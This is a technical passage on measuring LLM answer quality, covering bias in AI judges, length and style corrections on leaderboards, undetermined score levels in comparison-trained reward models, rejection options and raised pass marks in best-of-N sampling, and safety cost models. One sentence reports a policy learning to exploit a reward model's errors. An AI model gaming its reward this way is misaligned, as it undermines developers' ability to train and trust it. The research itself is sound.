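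A second possible reason is that w is larger when the judge sees both answers. A confident tone may attract little attention on its own but stand out beside a hesitant answer, much as the number of entries in Hsee's music dictionaries mattered only to people who saw both dictionaries.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) use a job interview to illustrate why matching matters. An interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a technical job may favour Alice because she speaks more fluently, even if Bob has stronger skills. If they speak equally well, comparing them can help the interviewer see who is better suited. The researchers tested judges on ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench and on adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human preferences.

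| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Adversarial pairs, scored separately | Adversarial pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

All four judges did better on ordinary pairs when they compared the two answers than when they scored each one separately, but comparing made all four do worse on adversarial pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than chance when comparing adversarial pairs. GPT-4o lost only about two points, and all four models are now old, so the size of the effect in current judges is uncertain. Jeong and colleagues also used plain scores for the ordinary pairs and finer, probability-weighted scores for the adversarial ones. Plain scores produce more ties, which may partly explain why separate scoring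 did worse on the ordinary pairs.

The judges often noticed the worse answer's weaknesses and still chose it. The researchers read the judges' explanations for 100 incorrect comparisons, and 64 described those weaknesses correctly. They therefore had judges write about each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, but lowered it from 67% to 64% on ordinary ones.

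Irrelevant features can also affect judges that score each answer separately, including the order in which the possible scores are listed. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a list of five scores with descriptions and changed only the order of the list. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose every position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position instead. Reordering the list changed which answer scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several random orders reduced the bias.

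### Matching answers on length and style

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can rise in a ranking just by writing more. Researchers correct for this by comparing answers of similar length or by estimating the effect of length and removing it from the results. Both methods resemble desirability matching because they try to eliminate the term w(f₁ − f₂). This parallel is an inference from the formula, as researchers developed the corrections for bias in model evaluations, not for faking on personality tests.

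*JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing AI judges, takes both answers in each pair from the same model. The correct answers average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561, so overall, length barely helps identify the correct answer. But the two answers in any one pair can still differ in length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) describes a stricter method, AdapAlpaca, which compares a model's answer with a reference answer from the same range of lengths. When its developers used it to evaluate models trained directly on people's comparisons, the training still improved the models' results, but by less than an evaluation without length matching had suggested.

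Matched pairs can also help train a judge that will later score single answers. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, took answers with known labels, such as "contains a hallucination", and had a model write a second answer to the same query that deserved the opposite label. They tried to keep style, length and topic the same, so that the two answers differed only in the labelled property. A second model checked each pair in both orders.

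The researchers trained a small judge on the single answers and the pairs together, then tested it on single answers for six criteria. Its average macro-F₁, a standard accuracy measure, was 90.4, compared with 87.9 for training on single answers alone and 75.9 for training on pairs alone. Merging two judges, each trained on one format, gave 86.6. The pairs added training examples as well as better contrasts, so matching itself may account for only part of the 2.5-point gain over single answers alone. Still, the experiment shows that relative judgments can improve an absolute judge when the pairs isolate the feature that decides the label.

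Developers can't match pairs when users supply the prompts and models write freely, so public leaderboards usually correct for style afterwards. In simplified form, they add the feature to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β(f_A − f_B))

Here f might be an answer's length, and β is the effect of length, estimated from all the comparisons. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a total difference of 1. If A's extra length accounts for 0.6 of that, the remaining difference is 0.4, and the corrected win rate is σ(0.4), or about 60%.

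AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which an AI judge compares models' answers, uses a correction of this kind. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), a regression separates the effects of quality and length, and the program then calculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to votes by human users, controlling for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended this to emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also controls for how long users waited for an answer.

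These corrections do less than matching because they leave the original judgments unchanged. If a judge looked only at length and never noticed an error, no adjustment can recover the verdict it would have given on two equally long answers. The regression estimates an average effect, so it may correct too much for some prompts and too little for others. It also corrects only for the features included in it. A leaderboard that controls for length and formatting does not correct for the assertive tone that misled Tripathi and colleagues' judges.

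Even a perfect correction depends on deciding what counts as irrelevant. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) acknowledges its assumption that a developer wants to compare two models as if their answers were equally long. This makes sense when the extra length is padding. But an answer about a toddler's painkiller may be longer because it tells the parent to check the child's weight and the medicine's strength, and setting the length difference to zero could then remove part of a real advantage. Personality tests have the same problem when the desirability of an answer is correlated with the trait being measured.

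## What a reward model trained on comparisons leaves undetermined

Correcting for length and style can make comparisons fairer, but even perfectly fair comparisons don't determine all of a reward model's scores. Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to prompt x, and add a constant c(x) to the scores of all answers to that prompt. This constant is a prompt offset, which can differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

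σ([r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)])

= σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The offset cancels, so the probability doesn't change. Training adjusts the scores only to make the recorded choices more probable, so every offset fits the data equally well. Collecting more comparisons won't determine the offset if both answers in each pair belong to the same prompt.

Ranking more than two answers doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores either. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer rankings, gives each answer a positive weight equal to e raised to its score. The chance that an answer comes first is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and later places are filled the same way from the remaining answers. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every weight by e^c, which cancels in each division and leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Calibrated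 Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 for every input. Every prompt then has the same total weight, as in ipsative scoring.

### Choosing within a prompt and across prompts

Whether the offset matters depends on what a developer does with the scores. The table uses the earlier scores for the spelling and painkiller answers and adds a third, worse answer for each prompt. The last column adds an offset of 16 to every score for the painkiller prompt.

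| Prompt | Answer | Original score | Score with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | A | 6 | 6 |
| Spelling | B | 5 | 5 |
| Spelling | C | 3 | 3 |
| Painkiller | A | −8 | 8 |
| Painkiller | B | −9 | 7 |
| Painkiller | C | −12 | 4 |

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer uses the one with the highest score. Answer A has the highest score for each prompt in both columns, so the offset doesn't change which answer the developer uses.

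Suppose the developer wants to keep the best three of the six answers as training data. The three spelling answers have the highest original scores, but with the offset, the top three are two painkiller overdose answers and one spelling answer. Both columns fit the annotators' comparisons equally well, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which selection is right.

Offsets also cause trouble when a developer combines several reward models to guard against the errors of any single one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own offset. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 20 points lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score, and the other models have no effect on which answer wins. An average still works, because the offsets combine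 into a single one.

Eisenstein and colleagues make the reward models comparable by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. With this penalty, a network that could fit every pair freely would score both the spelling pair and the painkiller pair at 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty gives the reward models a common offset but doesn't recover how good the answers are. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need it.

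### The prompt in place of the person

The prompt's overall level enters both scores with equal weight, so it cancels when the scores are compared. Ruth's and Ben's overall levels canceled in the same way on statements with equal loadings, which made the two look identical.

| Forced-choice questionnaire | Comparisons of answers |
|---|---|
| Person | Prompt |
| Statement | Answer to the prompt |
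| Utility of the statement | Score of the answer |
| Person's overall trait level | Overall quality of the answers to the prompt |
| Ruth and Ben | Spelling prompt and painkiller prompt |

This mapping is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental finding. The remedies also don't carry over completely. Unequal loadings or opposite keying can reveal a person's level, but the Bradley–Terry formula weights every score equally, so no choice of pairs within a prompt can reveal the prompt's level.

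Comparing answers to different prompts would help, because the difference between their scores includes c(x₁) − c(x₂). If such comparisons linked all the prompts, only one unknown constant would remain for the whole dataset. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. But annotators would need a shared standard for comparing an answer about spelling with one about a toddler's medicine.

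Absolute labels could also determine the scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that an answer's probabilities of passing two fixed quality thresholds determine its score, even if the amount of noise varies from answer to answer.

The two cases also differ in that traditional scoring erases a person's level, whereas Bradley–Terry training leaves the prompt's level undetermined. A trained reward model still gives each answer a definite number, which may contain information about level even though training on comparisons doesn't require this.

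### How a network can learn levels anyway

The proof allows a separate offset for every prompt, but a neural network can't adjust each prompt's scores independently because it uses the same parameters for all prompts. Sharing parameters is necessary because the training data are so sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an annotator typically compares each answer with only one other, so the model has to predict scores from features that many answers share.

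A simple reward model with two features shows what follows from this:

r = w₁ · (answer contains a factual error) + w₂ · (prompt is about medicine)

Each feature is 1 if true and 0 if false. On many prompts, annotators preferred accurate answers to inaccurate ones, so training might set w₁, the weight on the error feature, to −4. Both painkiller answers contain an error and both spelling answers are correct, so this weight lowers both painkiller scores by 4 and leaves the spelling scores unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt have therefore changed how the painkiller answers score relative to the spelling answers, even though nobody compared the two prompts.

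The medical feature, by contrast, is the same for both answers in every pair, so it cancels and the comparisons don't constrain w₂. If w₂ were 10, medical answers would score 10 points higher than their accuracy justified. In a real network, such weights depend on the pretrained model the developer started from and the details of training.

Even when comparisons determine a feature's weight, that feature can make absolute scores misleading. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, for example, the model may learn to reward length. Answers to spelling questions, which should be short, would then score low.

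Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that the level of the scores is at least systematic across prompts. They had five language models write 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts and averaged each model's reward scores for each prompt. A linear model predicted these averages from a numerical representation of the prompt alone. On new prompts, it explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in the scores from one reward model trained on comparisons. Arbitrary offsets would not be predictable from the prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts, with few answers to each, may push a network towards a single scale. Another possibility is that refusals get low scores whatever the prompt.

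Predictable levels can still be wrong, since a reward model that scored every medical answer 10 points too high would be easy to predict. The researchers also successfully used their predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable language model. This doesn't show that the levels are accurate, because the choice compares models on the same prompt, so any offset they share cancels.

A more direct test is whether good answers to some prompts score higher than bad answers to others. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *WildReward* on 948 answers from real conversations. They had a language model label each answer as well or badly received, based on the user's next message, then measured how often a reward model scored a well-received answer above a badly received one across the whole set. Their own reward model, trained on four levels of user satisfaction, did clearly better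 than several trained on comparisons, but the test favoured it because it had learned from the same kind of conversations and labels.

User satisfaction is also an imperfect standard, so absolute labels based on it can set the level of a reward model's scores incorrectly. Some users complained when a model correctly refused a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels. Without the corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

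### Selecting answers across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the levels matter to a developer who filters data. They pooled the answers to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and calculated the average human rating of the selected answers. They also measured how often the reward model correctly ranks two answers to the same prompt. Changing the offsets can affect the average rating of the selected answers but not the accuracy within prompts.

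They used the protocol to test whether teaching a reward model the right level improves its selections. The training data came from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. For a prompt with n answers, let eⱼ be the score of answer j minus its rating, and let ē be the average of these errors. If r̄ is the average score and h̄ the average rating, the mean squared error is

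(1/n) Σ(eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

The sum measures errors in the differences between answers, so adding the same offset to every score doesn't change it. The last term measures the error in the prompt's level. Suppose four answers have ratings of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the model gives them scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3. The differences are all correct, so the sum is 0. But every score is 2 points too high, so the last term is 4.

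Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the reward model:

- The correct-mean version used the whole formula.
- The permuted-mean version used the average rating from a randomly assigned prompt in place of h̄.
- The omitted-mean version left out the last term, so it learned only from the differences within each prompt.

All three started from the same language model and were trained on the same 5,239 prompts in the same order. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 1,123 new prompts.

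With a network of 1.7 billion parameters, the answers selected by the correct-mean version were rated 0.118 points higher on average than those selected by the omitted-mean version. But the omitted-mean version ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%), so a developer who relied on this accuracy would have picked the worse reward model for filtering. With a smaller network, the correct-mean version's selections were again rated higher, by 0.095 points, and its ranking accuracy was again lower, by 0.8 percentage points.

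The permuted-mean version shows that the gain came from having the right levels, rather than just from keeping the scores within a sensible range. It also had a target for each prompt's average score, but its selections were 0.111 points worse than the correct-mean version's with the larger network and 0.122 points worse with the smaller one.

In a second experiment, on pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, they also trained a standard Bradley–Terry model. The correct-mean version selected answers rated 0.180 points higher on average than the Bradley–Terry model's. Only part of this gain can be due to the levels, because Bradley–Terry training also ignores the size of rating differences. The gain over the omitted-mean version, which uses the size of those differences, was 0.060 points.

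### Removing the levels from finished reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also removed the levels from the scores of six existing reward models. Two small language models wrote twelve reference answers to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the average score of the reference answers from the scores of four answers that annotators had rated. This keeps the order of the answers within each prompt but makes the scores close to ipsative, because they now depend mainly on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt.

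Selecting answers by the original scores gave average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would have averaged 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would have averaged 3.73. Subtracting the reference averages lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models.

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Average rating of answers removed | Average rating of answers added | Change in selection's average |
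|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | Comparisons | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | Comparisons | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3 | Comparisons | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

Removing the levels from the original scores replaced good answers with worse ones, so the levels must have contained information about quality. If they had been arbitrary, removing them should have left the selections about as good as before, or improved them by taking out noise. The result is most interesting for the three models trained on comparisons, because their training loss would have been the same whatever the levels were. Shared parameters are a plausible source of the information, but the experiment doesn't test this.

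Subtracting the reference average might also have hurt by adding noise, since the reference answers imperfectly indicate a prompt's level. To check, the researchers subtracted only a fraction of the average, choosing the fraction on half the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was almost always zero. If the levels had been mostly noise, removing some of them should have helped. The size of the loss depended on which models wrote the reference answers, so the range of 0.07 to 0.33 is not a pure measure of the levels' value.

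The result also held on IFEval, a set of prompts with formatting and content rules that a program can check. Subtracting the reference averages lowered the share of selected answers that followed all the rules by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. With the same subtraction on a set of news summaries, the selected summaries covered less of the important content for five of the six reward models.

The original levels are still not accurate, because they partly reflect the kind of prompt instead of the quality of the answers. In HelpSteer2, the average human rating hardly varies from prompt to prompt beyond what chance would produce, yet differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. In a further test, every released reward model also gave lower scores to answers to longer prompts, while the human ratings showed no clear difference.

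Training on absolute labels didn't solve this by itself. Peng and colleagues designed their reward model to give comparable scores across prompts, but the HelpSteer answers it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six reward models.

A developer may also have good reasons not to select answers by their original scores. Doing so favours prompts that language models already answer well, and training data may need harder ones. Subtracting the reference averages brought in 28 to 91 more answers from the third of prompts with the worst-rated answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned language models on data selected in each way and found no clear difference between the resulting models, so selecting better-rated answers has not yet produced a better model.

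Accurate score levels don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 often failed to pick the best of four answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. About 74% of the variation in its scores and 81% of the variation in the labels lay between prompts, so the overall correlation mostly measured whether GPT-5 gave higher scores on prompts that had better answers. Accuracy on pairs from the same prompt doesn't test the levels at all. A developer who wants to filter a dataset and also choose the best answer to each prompt has to check both the levels and the accuracy within prompts.

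### What leaderboard ratings mean

Leaderboards apply the same formula to whole language models. On Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into one rating per model. Because the same models are compared on many prompts, the whole leaderboard has only one unknown constant instead of one for each prompt.

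Whoever calculates the ratings chooses this constant. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives the average model a rating of 1,000. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives that rating to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On both scales, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and a model with a 300-point lead about 85%.

On a leaderboard centred on the average model, a rating of 1,300 means that a model would beat an average competitor about 85% of the time. But like a normative score in personality testing, the rating only places the model relative to a population, so even the highest rating doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular use. An unchanged model's rating on such a leaderboard can also fall when stronger models join.

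Chatbot Arena collects some absolute judgments, because users can also vote that both answers are bad. But *RSI Arena* follows Chatbot Arena in counting such a vote as an ordinary tie, which gives each model half a win. Suppose model A wins 30 of 100 votes, model B wins 10, and 60 voters say that both are bad. A then gets 60% of the points, as it would if those 60 voters had called two excellent answers a tie. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves out the "both are bad" votes, which would give A 75%. Neither calculation shows that most voters said both answers were bad.

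Models can become much better at winning comparisons while users reject their answers about as often as before. Chen and colleagues found that the average rating of the models users saw on the Arena rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1,067 in August 2024, but users rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

The researchers then looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the voting happened, the share of decisive votes for the stronger model showed no trend. Users became less willing to accept either answer but kept choosing between the models in the same way.

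Harder prompts could have caused some of the extra rejections, but the rise remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time. The votes can't show whether people had raised their standards or had become better at noticing mistakes. In either case, a "both are bad" vote from 2024 doesn't mean quite the same as one from 2023.

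Chen and colleagues corrected for this drift by using unchanged models as a reference. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in rejections from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. The correction makes acceptance on a leaderboard comparable across months, but the standard is still whatever voters happened to accept in the starting month.

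## How to tell whether any answer is good enough

In best-of-N sampling, some answer always has the highest score, even when none of the N answers is fit to use. If a language model writes 32 answers to the parent's question about painkillers and all 32 recommend an overdose, the developer gets the answer with the smallest overdose. The developer can't reliably detect this from the scores of a reward model trained only on comparisons, because that training doesn't determine how high or low the scores for each prompt are overall.

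Preference data built from such samples have the same gap. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns when the preferred answer in each pair is the best of N. In the simplest case they analyse, the learned score is an unknown constant for the prompt plus a term that depends only on how the answer ranks among those the language model tends to give to that prompt. Apart from the constant, an answer that beats 90% of the language model's answers to a question about painkillers gets the same score as one that beats 90% of its answers to a question about spelling.

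Even with a meaningful pass mark, a reward model can wrongly pass bad answers. Suppose it passes 5% of them. If the developer generates 32 bad answers and the errors are independent, at least one passes 81% of the time, and best-of-N sampling picks one that passed. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this a false acceptance. They show that the risk grows with N on hard prompts, where the language model rarely writes a good answer. On easier prompts, a larger N also adds good answers that can be picked instead.

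### Letting annotators reject every answer

Rho and Lee's remedy starts by letting annotators reject both answers instead of choosing "A is better" or "B is better". Economists who study consumer choice call this an outside option, since a shopper can always leave without buying anything.

The model treats rejection as one more candidate. Each candidate has a score plus random noise, and the annotator picks whichever comes out highest. Only differences between scores matter, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so Rho and Lee can set the score of rejection to zero on every prompt and measure the answers from there. If R_A and R_B are the scores of the two answers, then

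P(choose A) = e^(R_A) / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

The 1 is e⁰, the weight of rejection. The table applies the formulas to invented scores for the two familiar prompts.

| Prompt | R_A | R_B | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Painkiller | −2 | −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

Among annotators who choose an answer, 73% choose A on both prompts, so ordinary comparisons would look the same, but the share of rejections differs. Adding 4 to both painkiller scores would now be detectable, because it would cut the predicted share of rejections from 84% to 9%. An answer's score is now the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses it over rejection, and Rho and Lee treat an answer as acceptable when R(x, y) > 0.

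A score of zero can represent different levels of quality on different prompts. Rho and Lee assume that each prompt has its own threshold, because people tolerate small errors in a creative answer that they would reject in a factual one. Their model learns how far an answer is above or below that threshold without estimating the threshold itself. This suits a developer deciding whether to show an answer. It is less suitable for deciding which of two answers to different prompts is better, because equal scores for a poem and a dosage table are measured from different thresholds.

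The formula also assumes that the noise in each answer's appeal is independent. If two answers each score −2, it predicts that the annotator will reject both 79% of the time. With ten such answers, the chance of rejecting them all falls to 42%, because each answer is another chance for the annotator to like something. That may be realistic for ten different poems, but an annotator who can recognise an overdose would reject all ten painkiller answers. Rho and Lee accept the assumption as an approximation and note that closely related options would need a richer model.

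Developers who collect rejections also have to avoid resampling the data until all the labels are equally frequent, as they often do when one label is rare. Suppose annotators reject both answers 10% of the time and choose each answer 45% of the time, and the developer resamples until each outcome makes up a third of the data. Every score then falls by about 1.5, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from economics, and an answer with a true score of 1 looks unacceptable. The order of the answers stays the same, so a test on ordinary pairs wouldn't reveal the mistake.

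Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could already mark both answers as invalid, but Wang and colleagues removed these cases before training.

Another approach is to include a refusal among the answers being compared. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a reward model for legal questions that a language model must answer from retrieved documents. If the documents don't contain the answer, a response that declines to answer beats any attempt. If they do, any attempt beats declining, and faithfulness to the documents and correctness count only in this second case. A wrong answer to an answerable question therefore beats a refusal. The refusal's rank indicates whether the question can be answered from the documents, but it doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

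### What a stricter pass mark costs

Rho and Lee tested the rejection option on film reviews. They trained Gemma-3-270M, a language model with only 270 million parameters, to write positive reviews, and gave it the openings of negative reviews to continue. They used an existing sentiment classifier to assign each continuation a true score from −1 to 1, and counted anything below zero as unacceptable. They simulated the annotators instead of using people, adding random noise to the true scores of two answers and to a score of zero for rejection, then recording the option with the highest resulting score. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

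With one answer per prompt, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable answers. With the best of 32, it accepted 210, even though the average true score was higher.

To counter this, Rho and Lee raise the pass mark as the number of candidates grows. They first find prompts on which fewer than 5% of answers seem acceptable and collect the reward model's scores for many answers to them. Let F(t) be the share of these scores at or below t. The pass mark τ_N for N candidates solves

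F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

If 95% of single answers to hard prompts score zero or less, a pass mark of zero wrongly accepts at most 5% of them. For 32 candidates, the formula raises the mark until 99.84% of single scores fall below it, so that all 32 fall below it about 95% of the time (0.9984³² ≈ 0.95). In the experiment, the mark was 0.599 for 16 candidates and 0.748 for 32.

The language model then writes 16 answers. If the best one exceeds the first mark, the process stops. Otherwise, the model writes 16 more, and the best of all 32 has to exceed the second mark. If that answer also falls short, the system can return nothing or pass the question to a person.

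| Method | Bad answers accepted | Good answers withheld | Accepted answers that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, pass mark of zero | 210 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Up to two batches of 16, pass mark of zero | 225 | 73 | 87.0% |
| Up to two batches of 16, raised pass marks | 63 | 548 | 94.3% |

(Rho and Lee mention 1,000 test prompts, but the results in their table add up to 2,000.)

The raised marks prevented 147 false acceptances, a 70% reduction. They also withheld 474 more good answers, about three for every bad one stopped. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a question about a toddler's medicine but not for a birthday poem. With the mark left at zero, working in batches cut running time by 22% but did not improve reliability.

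The calibration corrects for the number of candidates but not for the reward model's consistent errors. Rho and Lee use the reward model's scores both to find the hard prompts and to set the marks. If it consistently gave high scores to answers that confidently recommended an overdose, the painkiller prompt wouldn't look hard. The simulated annotators also fit the model's assumptions exactly, because the program produced their choices by the same rule. Real annotators differ in how readily they reject answers, and sentiment is much easier to judge than medical advice, so the 70% figure shows that the method can work but is little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

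### Two thresholds for an uncertain score

Rho and Lee's model gives every answer the same amount of noise. The reward model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* drops this assumption. As in Thurstone's original law, each answer has a mean score r and a spread s, and the probability of preferring the first answer to the second is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Comparisons can't determine this scale's zero, and they can't determine its unit either, because doubling every mean and every spread doesn't change any of the probabilities.

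Labels from two thresholds fix both. Suppose we know the probability q₁ that people judge an answer to reach a lower threshold τ₁, and the probability q₂ that they judge it to reach a higher one, τ₂. Converting the probabilities to standard deviations of a normal curve gives z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), and then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 1, and an answer reaches the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the spread is 1/(1 − 0) = 1 and the mean is 0 + 1·1 = 1. The lower threshold alone wouldn't be enough to determine the mean and spread, because an answer with a mean of 2 and a spread of 2 also reaches it 84% of the time. The higher threshold distinguishes the two answers, because the second would reach it 69% of the time instead of 50%.

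The spread matters when a developer wants to avoid bad answers. Suppose a second answer reaches the lower threshold in 69% of judgments and the higher one in 50%. Its mean is also 1, but its spread is 2. In a direct comparison, people would choose each answer half the time. But the second answer falls below the lower threshold in 31% of judgments, compared with 16% for the first.

The researchers trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. The datasets had no threshold labels, so the researchers created them by scoring the answers with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with DeepSeek models as judges. They set the two thresholds at matching percentiles near the bottom and top of those scores. The labels therefore reflect those models' standards. They are also normative, meaning that they depend on how an answer compares with the others in the dataset. If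 every answer recommended an overdose, those recommending the smallest overdoses would still reach the higher threshold.

In simulations with known means and spreads, the thresholds allowed the model to recover both. On real data, the threshold labels helped, but unevenly. A reward model trained on the MultiPref dataset with these labels picked the better answer on RewardBench 78% to 82% of the time, depending on the labels' source. Without them, it scored 73%, and two Bradley–Terry versions scored 72% and 76%. On a second benchmark, however, one of those Bradley–Terry models scored 59.3%, compared with 56.3% for the model trained with Skywork's labels. For models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the threshold labels helped on both benchmarks. Most of the gain on RewardBench remained when the researchers used only half the labels.

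They also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling and policy training, and judged the results with a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b. Threshold labels improved the selected answers, and penalising answers with a large spread improved the selection further. In policy training, the version without threshold labels soon deteriorated as the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors, while the versions with these labels stayed stable.

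These experiments can't show how much of the gain came from fixing the zero and the unit. Labels from Skywork and the DeepSeek models contain a good deal of information about answer quality, so they would probably have helped even a reward model whose zero and unit were already fixed. The two benchmarks also test only whether a reward model can identify the better answer. They don't show whether an answer that reaches the higher threshold would satisfy a pharmacist, which depends on who supplies the labels.

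### Safe or unsafe

An earlier design drew the line with a written rule. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers also compared pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harm comparisons and the labels trained a cost model, whose score C rises with harmfulness. For a pair in which answer 1 is the more harmful, the training loss is

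−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. An unsafe answer is more harmful than the imaginary one and a safe answer is less harmful, so the boundary does the same job as Rho and Lee's rejection option. Both painkiller answers would get positive costs, with the larger overdose higher, and the cost model would record both facts about the pair.

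Dai and colleagues wanted every answer from the trained policy to have a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to guarantee, they constrained the average cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting weakness "safety compensation". For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so the policy meets the constraint despite the dangerous answer.

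Several later methods tightened the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires it to hold with high probability, and a method described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Such guarantees are useful only to the extent that a cost of zero separates safe answers from harmful ones. The high-confidence method trains its cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss on harm comparisons and treats scores above zero as harmful. Unless the training also uses safe-or-unsafe labels, that zero is arbitrary, and a guarantee based on it gives little assurance against harm.

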